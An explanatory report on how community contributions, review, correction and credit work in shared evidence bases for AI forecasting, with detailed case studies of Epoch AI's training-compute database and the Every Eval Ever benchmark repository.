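# Community contribution, peer review and credit in shared evidence bases for AI forecasting

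## What a shared evidence base for AI forecasting is

An evidence base for AI forecasting is a maintained, public collection of data, questions or analyses that people use when they predict how artificial intelligence will develop. They might estimate how much computation the largest AI models will use in three years, or when a model will pass a given test. Most forecasters take their facts from databases, score tables and question archives that many other people have filled in, so the gaps and mistakes in those collections carry over into the forecasts. A contributor is anyone who supplies an entry, correction, question, forecast, review or method to an evidence base. A maintainer is a person with the authority to accept, change or reject what contributors send.

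### A chart and its points

Researchers have charted the growth of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In a 2018 post for OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez plotted a trend through 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) plotted 121 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 on, with a separate trend of about ten months for the very largest models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, has since expanded the 2022 dataset to more than 3,700 models. Its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, now shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold each year since 2020, or doubling every 5.2 months.

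Each point on the chart is an estimate. Epoch AI has two estimates of the compute used to train Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The first starts from the 1,720,320 hours of chip time that Meta reported. Multiplying that by the chip's peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second, and assuming that 40% of the capacity did useful work, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second multiplies the model's 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of its training text. At six operations per parameter per token, this gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

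The two results differ by 9%, but Llama 2 is one of the best-documented models in the database. Anthropic published far less about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch AI inferred its training compute from its test scores. When the staff tried this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database. Coverage, the share of the cases belonging in an evidence base that it actually includes, can therefore be high for models but low for training compute, the number a forecaster needs.

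Owen and Rahman, who wrote the database's documentation, name 32 people who collected the data and thank the makers of eleven outside lists where the collectors found models.

Forecasts then rely on the chart. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators would like to know how many models will exceed that threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used 296 models from Epoch AI's database to project that 103 to 306 will do so by the end of 2028 (90% interval), up from roughly 30 in April 2025.

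The database also helps resolve forecasting questions. One example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The question resolves on the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise on Epoch AI's estimate, however unsure Epoch AI is of it. When the question opened, the largest known model had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the threshold. Epoch AI gives its highest confidence label, "Confident", to entries it considers accurate within a factor of three, so the outcome could depend on a difference smaller than the error allowed in even those entries.

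### Five kinds of resource

One kind of shared evidence base is a **model database**, such as Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's database holds facts about each model, such as its developer, release date and training compute, with notes on provenance (where a value came from, who produced it and how). Contributors can point out a missing model, supply a value with its source, or report a mistake.

**Pooled benchmark results.** A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The scores are scattered across papers, company announcements and public rankings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that brings them into one format, with results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can add scores, write software that converts other people's files, or propose changes to the format. A score alone is not much use in such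 a pool, because it depends partly on how the test was run. Different testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because they used different testing software. It also matters who ran the test, since developers have an obvious interest in high scores for their own models. A score that a developer reports for its own model is called a first-party result.

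In **crowd-written benchmarks**, contributors write the test problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each contributor had to submit a question, its answer and a worked solution. Others reviewed questions or reported errors once the exam was public. If an error in the answer key goes uncorrected, a model that answers the question correctly is marked wrong.

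**Forecasting questions with their aggregate forecasts.** On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, people attach probabilities or dates to questions about the future. An aggregate forecast combines their individual forecasts into one probability or date. The number of forecasters can be small. In one Metaculus (2024) listing, the aggregate for the gap in 2030 between the largest models of authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries is based on 24 forecasters, and an aggregate on Chinese training hardware is based on eight.

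Each question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how it is settled. "Will AI training runs keep growing?" becomes a forecasting question only once someone has specified which runs count, whose estimate decides and what happens if nobody publishes one. Criteria sometimes fail. In January 2025 Metaculus annulled a question to which its forecasters had given a 90% chance, so nobody can use it to judge whether 90% was a good forecast. Contributors can therefore help by proposing questions or making them more precise, as well as by forecasting. Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* tried to pool the work of writing and settling questions too, with an open dictionary of AI terms for question writers, a council of researchers to judge difficult cases, and 76 ready-made questions.

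**Published forecasting models** are calculations, written out in full, that lead from data and assumptions to a forecast. For one such model, Kumar and Manning needed a growth rate for the computation devoted to AI. Epoch AI's data gave them 6.3-fold a year, and another analyst's study gave 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight and got 4.1-fold. They call this weighting subjective and also report results for other weightings. A contributor to such a model can dispute an input, rerun the calculation with a different value, or argue that the whole structure is wrong.

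These resources draw on one another. Some compute estimates are based on benchmark scores, compute estimates are used to resolve forecasting questions, and Owen and Rahman list a Metaculus database among the places where Epoch AI's collectors found models. If one resource's data was copied from another, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### The stages of a contribution

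A contribution can pass through seven stages: submission, intake check, peer review, inclusion, use, correction and credit. Not every resource has all of them.

A submission may be as informal as an email or as structured as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a set of files that a maintainer can accept or refuse. The intake check is the test, run by software or a person, that a submission must pass before it is added. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors tested the difficulty of their questions on several leading AI models, and questions that the models could answer were rejected. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human reviewers. Those reviewers carried out peer review, in which people with relevant expertise judge a contribution's substance before or after publication.

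A shared evidence base often has more than one level of inclusion. Under Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from 2023 and 2024, a model that an outsider added to the database was marked "Unverified" until the database manager had looked at it, and the public view of notable systems omitted unverified models.

At the stage of use, someone downloads the data and has to decide how far to trust it. Kumar and Manning excluded 2024 because new models enter the database some months late and the year looked incomplete. They also warn of selection bias, which is error caused by systematic differences between the cases included and those left out. Their counts are probably too low because they used Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many less notable ones.

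Shared evidence bases correct errors under one of two policies. Epoch AI's guide had maintainers overwrite the wrong value. In Every Eval Ever, nobody may change an accepted record. Batzner and colleagues plan to add a corrected record and keep the old one in the repository with a pointer to its replacement. Overwriting gives readers a cleaner table, but anyone who wants to reproduce last year's forecast then needs last year's copy of the data.

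Credit comes last and takes very different forms. People whose questions were accepted for Humanity's Last Exam were offered co-authorship of its paper. Users of the 2022 compute dataset were supposed to cite nine people by name, whereas the suggested citation in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) names only the organisation. Forecasters mostly get a score. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. None of these rewards directly measures a marginal contribution, the difference that one contributor's input makes to the quality of the joint result. This difference is hard to observe when there is participation skew, meaning that a few contributors account for most of the work or influence.

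### Four activities called review

People use the word "review" for at least four activities, and they catch different errors.

The software behind Every Eval Ever checks a submission's format by confirming that the required fields are present and that numeric fields contain numbers. Both LLaMA scores can pass this check, and so can an invented score if it is formatted correctly.

In an expert review, someone who knows the subject judges the content. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam held graduate degrees in their fields and graded questions against a written rubric. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round. How thorough a review is depends on how much time reviewers have. Epoch AI told its reviewers to look for values that seemed blatantly wrong and to spot-check newcomers' work with particular care, but did not expect them to redo all of a contributor's work.

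Replication means redoing the work. The two estimates for Llama 2 come close to this, though in a stricter replication a second person would make the second estimate without having seen the first. Replication is the most convincing of the four when it succeeds, but it also costs the most. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 combinations of model and benchmark in their repository would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, and they consider even this a vast underestimate, so nobody is likely to replicate the whole collection.

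Critique after publication can question choices that the other three leave alone. Sevilla and colleagues objected that Amodei and Hernandez had used a small sample of 15 systems, and that fitting a single line through them mixed ordinary models with a new class of very large ones. Another researcher, Alex Lyzhov, had meanwhile added seven later models to the same 15 and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Every data point in both analyses could have passed a format check, an expert's reading and a replication, and the two doubling times would still have differed by a factor of seven or more. But critique arrives late, after people have used the result, and nothing obliges a maintainer to record it. AI Impacts, a project that documents what is known about the future of AI, tries to address this by continuously revising its pages and noting outstanding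 disagreements on them.

### Degrees of openness

Maintainers call nearly all of these resources open, which can mean only that people may view them. Some material is withheld even from view, sometimes deliberately. Humanity's Last Exam keeps a set of questions private so that its organisers can tell whether a model has real ability or its developer has fitted it to the published questions.

Epoch AI releases its data under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, so anyone who credits the source may copy and rework it. The licence allowed two researchers with no authority over the database to build a forecast on it.

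Many shared evidence bases accept suggestions, which is easy to do, but far fewer let contributors edit the content themselves. Epoch AI, for example, takes reports of errors and missing models by email. Every Eval Ever comes close to allowing edits, because contributors prepare the file that will go into the repository, but a core maintainer still has to merge it.

A resource is open to govern when contributors have a say in its rules. Batzner and colleagues let any contributor propose a change to the format, which the maintainers then decide on by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote with the dissent recorded. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions. At Epoch AI, the staff set the rules and have changed them over time. In the older guide, a model counted as highly cited, and therefore notable, at 1,000 citations. In the June 2026 documentation, the threshold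 is 5,000. Kumar and Manning used the lower threshold, so anyone who repeats their forecast with today's list will start from models chosen by a different rule.

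## How a model enters Epoch AI's database

In 2023 and early 2024, anyone could use a public form to submit a model that was missing from Epoch AI's database. The database manager reviewed outside submissions before including them, while staff could enter models directly. The contributor guide Epoch AI published in those years describes the whole process, including the reviewer's checklist and the handling of disputes.

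### From the form to the table

Only three fields were mandatory: the model's name, its publication date and the time of the last change, which the software filled in automatically. Volunteers could leave out training compute, and the reviewer could complete even the mandatory fields. The model needed reliable documentation and had to learn from data, which ruled out hand-written algorithms. People who knew only that a model existed could add its name to a list for the database manager to research, and Epoch AI ran a bounty programme that paid for identifying missing systems. The guide mentions no payment for finding a wrong value, though checking a value can take much longer than noticing that a model is missing.

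Contributors who gave a compute figure were supposed to record their working in a notes field, including the table and page of the paper each number came from. If the calculation had more than about five terms, they linked to a notebook with the code. With these notes, a review can take minutes, because the reviewer can open the paper at the right page and check one number. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the current description of the database's fields, 1,690 of the 3,731 models have notes.

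Using a checklist, reviewers made sure that the mandatory fields were complete, checked the confidence label, confirmed that the calculations followed Epoch AI's guidelines, and judged whether the values looked reasonable. For the last check, they compared the model's size and compute with those of other models from the same year. They did not have to replicate the work. The comparison catches a misplaced exponent but not an error of a factor of two. It also makes reviewers suspicious of models that depart from the trend, including the real departures that forecasters would most like to know about.

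The last item on the checklist works only if the guidelines are right, and in one place they conflict. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an article on its methods, has a table of formulas for different network layers. For convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, the formula correctly includes the filter size, since each output value takes one multiplication and one addition per filter weight. A worked example in the same article leaves out the filter size and squares the image's height and width instead. For the example's 400-by-400 images and 5-by-5 filters, the table's formula gives 1.6 × 10⁸ operations per image, while the example gives 1.0 × 10¹², or 6,400 times as many. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the current documentation, repeats the example's version. A reviewer who checked a convolutional network against that page could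 approve a figure that is far too high, although the comparison with other models of the same year would probably expose an error of this size.

An entry kept its "Unverified" label until the manager had reviewed it. Anyone who later spotted a mistake could comment on the cell, giving reasons and ideally a better figure, and users outside Epoch AI could send an email. A maintainer then decided which value was right, updated the cell, replied and closed the thread. If nobody could supply a correct value, the maintainer labelled the entry "Wrong", which removed it from the public view of notable systems but kept it in the database.

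Adding new data to an existing entry put more of the burden on the proposer. A maintainer who doubted the data replied with reasons and left the thread open, but could reject the proposal if the proposer did not answer within a week. The database manager was also supposed to arrange periodic spot checks of existing entries. The guide doesn't set a schedule or sample size for these checks, so it is hard to know how many old errors they would have caught.

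### Working out the compute for ImageGPT

Most of the judgement in an entry goes into the training compute. Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI reported that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one day's work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI's estimate is:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

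OpenAI supplied only the 2,500. The 125 trillion operations per second is Nvidia's figure for the V100's peak speed in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, with the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits built for this kind of arithmetic. OpenAI did not say which number format it used, so Epoch AI assumed FP16 because large companies have the engineers and a strong financial reason to make big training runs efficient.

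The 0.3 is the utilisation rate, the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and other chips. Epoch AI normally assumes 0.3 to 0.4, and it chose the lower end here because tensor cores reach full speed only when a network's dimensions suit them.

A reviewer could dispute either assumption. The table shows how far the answer then moves.

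| Change to the calculation | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Utilisation of 0.5 | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.7 |
| Utilisation of 0.4 | 1.1 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| Utilisation of 0.25 | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| Utilisation of 0.1 | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 0.33 |
| Effective speed four times lower | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 0.25 |

The utilisation rates all have some support. Epoch AI estimates 0.3 to 0.5 for large training runs, the reported figure for the language model GPT-3 is 0.25, and a 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra assumes 0.1 for developers who do not try hard to optimise. The last row is based on another entry, MedBERT, which was trained on one V100 for a week. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used tensor cores, and Epoch AI estimates that this missing information alone could change the compute estimate by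 a factor of four.

Within the usual range of utilisation, the number format matters more than the utilisation rate. A reviewer with an hour would do better to search OpenAI's paper and code for the format than to argue about whether utilisation was 0.3 or 0.4. The rate is also usually hard to settle, since Epoch AI has recorded one for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

The other main method counts the operations in the network itself. It avoids both assumptions, and Epoch AI prefers it when there is enough information. A forward pass, in which the network processes one training example, takes about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes about twice as many. Adding the two passes gives the six operations per parameter per token in the Llama 2 estimate.

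Epoch AI advises using both methods to check one against the other. For the few models where it could do so, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. But those models' developers had published enough for two separate calculations, so the agreement is a poor guide to the error in sparsely documented entries.

### Confidence labels and trend lines

The contributor guide defined the confidence labels by the kind of evidence behind an entry. An entry was "Confident" if the developers or other sources had reported all the inputs, "Likely" if Epoch AI had assumed some of them, and "Speculative" if the estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI redefined the labels numerically in June 2024. Each now stands for a 90% confidence interval, so the true value should fall within the stated range for nine out of ten entries with that label.

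| Label | 90% interval | Range if applied to ImageGPT (FLOP) | Equivalent growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× | 2.7 × 10²¹ to 2.4 × 10²² | 8 months |
| Likely | Within 10× | 8.1 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10²² | 17 months |
| Speculative | Within 31× | 2.6 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²³ | 26 months |

The last column converts the error into time. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a model whose compute estimate is three times too high looks eight months newer than it is.

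An estimate that assumes an ordinary utilisation rate still counts as "Confident". MedBERT is labelled "Likely" because its number format is unknown. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. Each entry has a single label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, which reflects the least certain of the three. A user who filters out "Speculative" entries may therefore lose some well-established parameter counts.

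Errors of this size distort a trend line less than a single point if they are independent, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. Suppose 100 models are spread evenly over six years, compute really grows fivefold a year, and every estimate is "Likely". The standard error of the fitted slope is σ√(12/N)/T, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one estimate, N is the number of models and T is the number of years. A 90% interval of plus or minus one power of ten gives σ ≈ 0.61 powers of ten. The slope's standard error is then about 0.035 powers of ten per year, and the fitted growth rate would fall between 4.4-fold and 5.7-fold a year nine times out of ten.

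With 20 models instead of 100, the range widens to 3.7-fold to 6.7-fold. Real differences between models add more scatter. For comparison, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for frontier language models since 2020.

Errors that many entries share do not cancel out, however many models are added. Suppose estimators assume a utilisation rate of 0.3 throughout the six years, while developers raise theirs from 0.3 to 0.6. The latest estimates would then be half the true values, and fivefold annual growth would appear as about 4.5-fold. This is a realistic worry. Epoch AI notes evidence that utilisation at the top laboratories was improving rapidly, and Google reported 56.5% for its language model LaMDA.

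In the 2022 paper behind the database, Sevilla and colleagues allowed only for independent errors in their estimates of training compute. To calculate confidence intervals, they multiplied each estimate by a separate random number between one half and two. They chose the factor of two because their two estimation methods had differed by about that much on a few papers. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 4.3 to 9.0 months for 72 ordinary models from 2010 on, and 7.7 to 17.1 months for 16 very large ones. Epoch AI now allows a factor of three even for its "Confident" entries, so those intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

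Counts of models above a threshold are more sensitive to individual errors than trend slopes are, because one wrong entry near the threshold can change the count. Epoch AI's list of models over 10²⁵ FLOP includes Aramco Metabrain AI, with a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering that estimate by 10% would take the model off the list.

### Which models count as notable

Analysts often use only the models that Epoch AI marks as notable, which make up 1,128 of the 3,731. The section on models in *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses these models to examine where frontier systems come from and what it takes to build them. The notability rules therefore affect statistics beyond Epoch AI's own charts.

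Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of six criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- at least equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

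Since the contributor guide was written, Epoch AI has raised the citation threshold from 1,000 and added the cost criterion. Together these changes probably shift the list away from moderately cited academic work and towards expensive company models. The cost criterion also affects trends. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the cost threshold is 1% of that record, so it rises with each new record. Compute among models that qualify only by cost will then rise partly because the threshold does.

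Citations also take years to accumulate, so the other criteria mostly determine which recent models are included. Sevilla and colleagues had the same problem in 2022 and chose models from 2020 onward subjectively. A script updates citation counts every month, and an old paper can cross the threshold long after its release. Two analysts who download the notable models of 2020 in different years may therefore get different lists.

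Staff use their judgement in applying several of the criteria. To count as state of the art, a model normally needs the best result on a recognised benchmark, one with at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI also accepts other convincing evidence. For example, it counts GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, because its developers compared it with rival models on a weather database, although that database is not a formal benchmark.

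Epoch AI counts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, as historically significant even though it has no paper of its own. A related theoretical work doesn't qualify because nobody trained a model for it. Epoch AI rejected the models in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because they were small, not highly cited and not aimed at record performance. Staff may also admit a model that is unusually cheap to run on an important task, even if other models score higher.

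This discretion lets Epoch AI include important models that fixed rules would miss. But an outsider cannot rebuild the list from the written criteria alone, and those criteria do not always agree. On the dataset's main page, Epoch AI still gives the citation threshold as 1,000, and the changelog has no entry for the rise to 5,000. Epoch AI also defines frontier models as the top ten by training compute at release in its overview, but as the top five in its description of the fields.

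### Automated search and labelling

By 2026 Epoch AI had come to rely mainly on software to find new models. The software searches for releases every week through Google's search interface, and staff add models they find themselves. Epoch AI's *Database updates* describes near-daily additions, with some details added later. Staff may enter a model without a compute estimate and calculate one when they have time. Outsiders can email to suggest a model or report a mistake. An older Epoch AI page for the database also invites suggestions through a public form, which may still work.

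The new routine is faster and steadier. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, though less prominent ones can take months. The weekly search also doesn't depend on a volunteer's interest in a particular field, such as speech recognition, although gaps in coverage remain.

The older arrangement had some advantages for reviewing. The form and guide steered outsiders towards a structured entry with sources and working, whereas an email has no set format. A comment on a cell stays beside the disputed number, where the next editor can find it, but other users can't see an emailed objection unless staff copy it into the notes. The 2026 pages on inclusion and updates do not include a reviewer's checklist or a procedure for disputes. Staff may well follow both internally, but outsiders have fewer published standards to hold them to.

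Software now also fills in one field that a reviewer would otherwise have to research, the number format used in training. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes the process. A script collects a model's technical report and published code, searches them for terms such as "fp16", and keeps 3,000 characters on either side of each match. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, extracts the relevant evidence from each source. It then compares the findings, giving technical reports priority over code, which the developers may have changed since, and either assigns a format or reports that it found no information. The process identified a format for 272 of 837 notable models.

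To test the process, staff labelled 194 rows by hand and found that the software was wrong on eight of them. The current documentation reports this as a 4% error rate on 192 models. With so few errors, the true rate for similar models could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. Most of the mistakes occurred when the format had to be inferred from clues such as the hardware of the time. The language model sometimes gave a firm answer based on weak evidence, or its output was too confident when sources conflicted. The error rate is therefore likely to be higher for poorly documented models, which are also where staff most need help. If staff use the label to look up a chip's peak speed, a wrong format on a V100 could make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of up to four.

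## How benchmark results from many sources are pooled

Contributors to a shared evidence base usually copy benchmark scores from papers, company announcements or leaderboards, which are tables that rank models by score. Unlike a compute estimate, a score needs no calculation at this stage, but the contributor has to copy it correctly and record enough about the test for others to know which scores they can compare.

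### From a notebook to an editable website

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties organisation, launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017 because there was no good single place to look up the best results in machine learning. It wanted to know which kinds of AI would soon raise legal, political and safety questions. For *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) drew on eight existing collections, including a website on computer vision and a history of chess programs, and searched research papers for results these lacked. They published the data on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could contribute, in a notebook combining text, data and code.

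The notebook had three levels. A problem, such as image classification, had one or more metrics, usually tied to a test dataset. Each metric had measurements, which were the scores of particular systems at particular times. Eckersley and Nasser could also list a problem that had no metric yet, which would be missing from a collection built only from published scores.

EFF's *AI metrics* asked contributors above all for results at or near the best performance at the time. These results are enough to chart record scores, but a forecaster can learn little from them about how far ordinary systems lagged behind. An import script also skipped 34 object-detection results, according to the notebook's printout.

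People still used EFF's data. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among the data providers for the first AI Index. In 2018, Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended EFF's notebook as the dataset for anyone who wanted to forecast AI trends, although nobody was updating it by then.

Papers with Code, a website started in 2018, linked papers to their code and to leaderboards for each task. Anyone could edit the leaderboards. Coursera, citing one of the site's creators, says the site had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, all under an open licence. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many of its scores were wrong or how many results it missed, so forecasters who used it lacked even a rough error rate like Epoch AI's 4% for number formats.

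Meta, which had acquired Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a company that offers a replacement, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July in *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025*. According to the forum CSPaper, Meta gave no warning, and users first noticed on 26 July that the address redirected to GitHub. The site's open licence allowed others to keep a copy, and an archive on GitHub still holds snapshots of the papers, datasets, methods and scores. The archive is good enough for studying trends up to the closure, but no one adds new models to it.

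In May 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts AI models and datasets, launched a new site under the Papers with Code name. AI agents read papers and build the site's leaderboards. Rogge wrote on Hacker News (2026) that he was verifying the results himself for now, and that he had started with influential papers he knew to hold record scores. About a week after the launch, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Rogge, 2026) reported about 3,000 results. Anyone can submit a paper, and AI then adds the topic labels, code links and scores.

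A reviewer who knows the models well will probably notice an implausible score. But at two minutes per result, checking 3,000 results takes 100 hours, and checking the roughly 230,000 in Every Eval Ever would take one person nearly four years of full-time work.

### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

The Every Eval Ever repository launched in February 2026 as a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions who want to improve how people report AI tests. As of 4 May 2026, it covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues designed its record format using structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110 more.

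Each record describes one test run of one model. It first shows whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a document, and whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor, so users can separate first-party results from the rest. The record then identifies the model and how the tester accessed it, because the same model can give different answers through different services. It next lists the settings, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers. It then gives the results, with the metric, its scale and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional companion file holds every question, answer and individual score.

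The metric field can matter a great deal. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the model's total error on the text, divided by the text's length and then exponentiated, but testers count length in different units. Batzner and colleagues found perplexities of 10.86 for OPT-6.7B and 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when counting per token, and 12.29 and 8.79 when counting per word. Llama's perplexity is about 50% lower than OPT's on the first measure and 28% lower on the second, although each model's total error is the same in both. Pooling the two measures under the single heading "perplexity" would give the wrong rate of progress.

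Batzner and colleagues made most fields optional because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. They calculated how often each field is filled in, giving the 31 formats equal weight.

| Field | Average share of records with a value |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or dataset of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
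| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum length of an answer | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

Weighting all formats equally makes the collection look better documented than it is, because the larger formats are missing more information. Over 98% of all runs have no known service. For most scores, the repository marks the information as missing, so a user who wants to explain a surprising result has to go back to the original paper.

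Contributors rarely type records by hand. Batzner and colleagues supply converters, programs that translate the logs of three widely used testing tools: HELM from Stanford, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. The community has added converters for at least 15 other sources, mostly leaderboards, but 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. If 2% of alphaXiv's scores were wrong, that source alone would add about 3,250 false results to the repository.

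### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

The two MMLU results for Meta's LLaMA 65B are 63.7 and 48.8. Guessing among the four options would score 25, so the first result is 38.7 points above chance and the second only 23.8.

The difference attracted attention in 2023, when the lower score appeared on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that administer MMLU: the exam's original code, HELM and the lm-eval-harness. Such programs can have the model write the letter of its answer, as in Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The choice changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. According to Analytics India Magazine, the rival model Falcon dropped below LLaMA when the researchers averaged the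 three programs' results.

A software bug may have caused part of the gap. Users on a Hugging Face discussion page reported that the harness tokenized text in a way that disadvantaged LLaMA models, and that the scores looked normal after two fixes.

Every Eval Ever keeps both LLaMA scores. Averaging them would give 56.25, a score that neither run produced. Deleting the lower one would help a forecaster who compares LLaMA with models tested on HELM, but would hurt one whose other scores all come from the old harness. A trend line needs scores from the same software, and only the user knows which software that is. Batzner and colleagues therefore give each run its own identifier and let users decide which runs to compare or merge. They plan to publish tools for this.

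The argument for counting both LLaMA scores as valid records works best when both tests were sound. If the token fault caused much of the gap between them, the score of 48.8 reflects one version of the harness more than it reflects LLaMA. A user could filter out that version only if the contributor had recorded it.

The origin of the higher score is also uncertain. Batzner and colleagues attribute 63.7 to HELM, while Analytics India Magazine attributes it to the original MMLU code. CodeSOTA's *LLaMA-65B*, which uses archived data from Papers with Code, shows only one MMLU score, 63.4, from the model's own paper. Visitors to the Papers with Code leaderboard would not have learned from it that another tester had found a score nearly 15 points lower.

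### Errors that pass validation

Contributors can run the automatic validation on their own computers, and a bot can run it again on the pull request. The validation checks the format of the fields and whether any companion file exists. It also warns about probable duplicates, which are records with the same model, benchmark, metric and tester, but does not reject them. The two LLaMA records trigger no warning because they name different testing software. A third score with no software named would trigger a warning but still be accepted. A core maintainer then reviews and merges the submission, though the contributor guide has no checklist for this review like the one Epoch AI once gave its reviewers.

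If a contributor types 73.6 instead of 63.7, the record passes validation, as would an invented score. Only a person or program that reads the source will find these errors, and with over 200,000 results the maintainers cannot open every source.

The repository also lists some models under more than one spelling. Among its most tested models, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has 604. Combined, they would move from seventh place to second, just ahead of GPT-4. "Gemini-2.5-Pro" and "Gemini 2.5 Pro" are also separate entries, and "Human" counts as a model. The true number of models is therefore probably below 22,235, and a forecaster who searches for only one spelling of Claude 3.5 Sonnet will miss about half of its results.

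Converters can also create errors. When the lm-eval-harness converter finds no numeric score for a question, it enters zero and marks the answer as incorrect. The validator accepts this because zero is a valid score. Anyone who uses the companion file to estimate how hard each question is will then overestimate the difficulty of that question.

The companion files can also expose faults that a table of final scores would not reveal. Batzner and colleagues reran three older language models on 14 benchmarks and compared the individual scores with Stanford's official HELM records, making 42 comparisons in all. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records gave the model Pythia-6.9B a zero. The model had produced answers, but each began with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop, so it scored an empty answer. The rerun kept the full answers, which earned low scores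 above zero.

In another benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, both sides had 1,000 questions with identical numbering, but none of the questions matched. An update to a common data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same instructions with the same random seed selected different products. Batzner and colleagues discovered this because they matched questions by content. Matching by number would have paired unrelated questions without warning.

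Disagreement between two runs isn't always an error. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed. The test uses random sampling, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. If it has probability p of being right, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If two independent runs each answer a question correctly with probability p, they agree on whether it was answered correctly with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 92% when p is 0.04. If p varies from question to question around the same average, average agreement rises by twice the variance of p, because very easy and very hard questions nearly always give the same result. Chance alone could therefore produce 92% agreement. The calculation is approximate here because the official records kept one answer per question and the rerun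 kept five.

All of these diagnoses required the individual answers. If a contributor has copied only a final score from a paper, nobody can repeat the comparison without running the test again.

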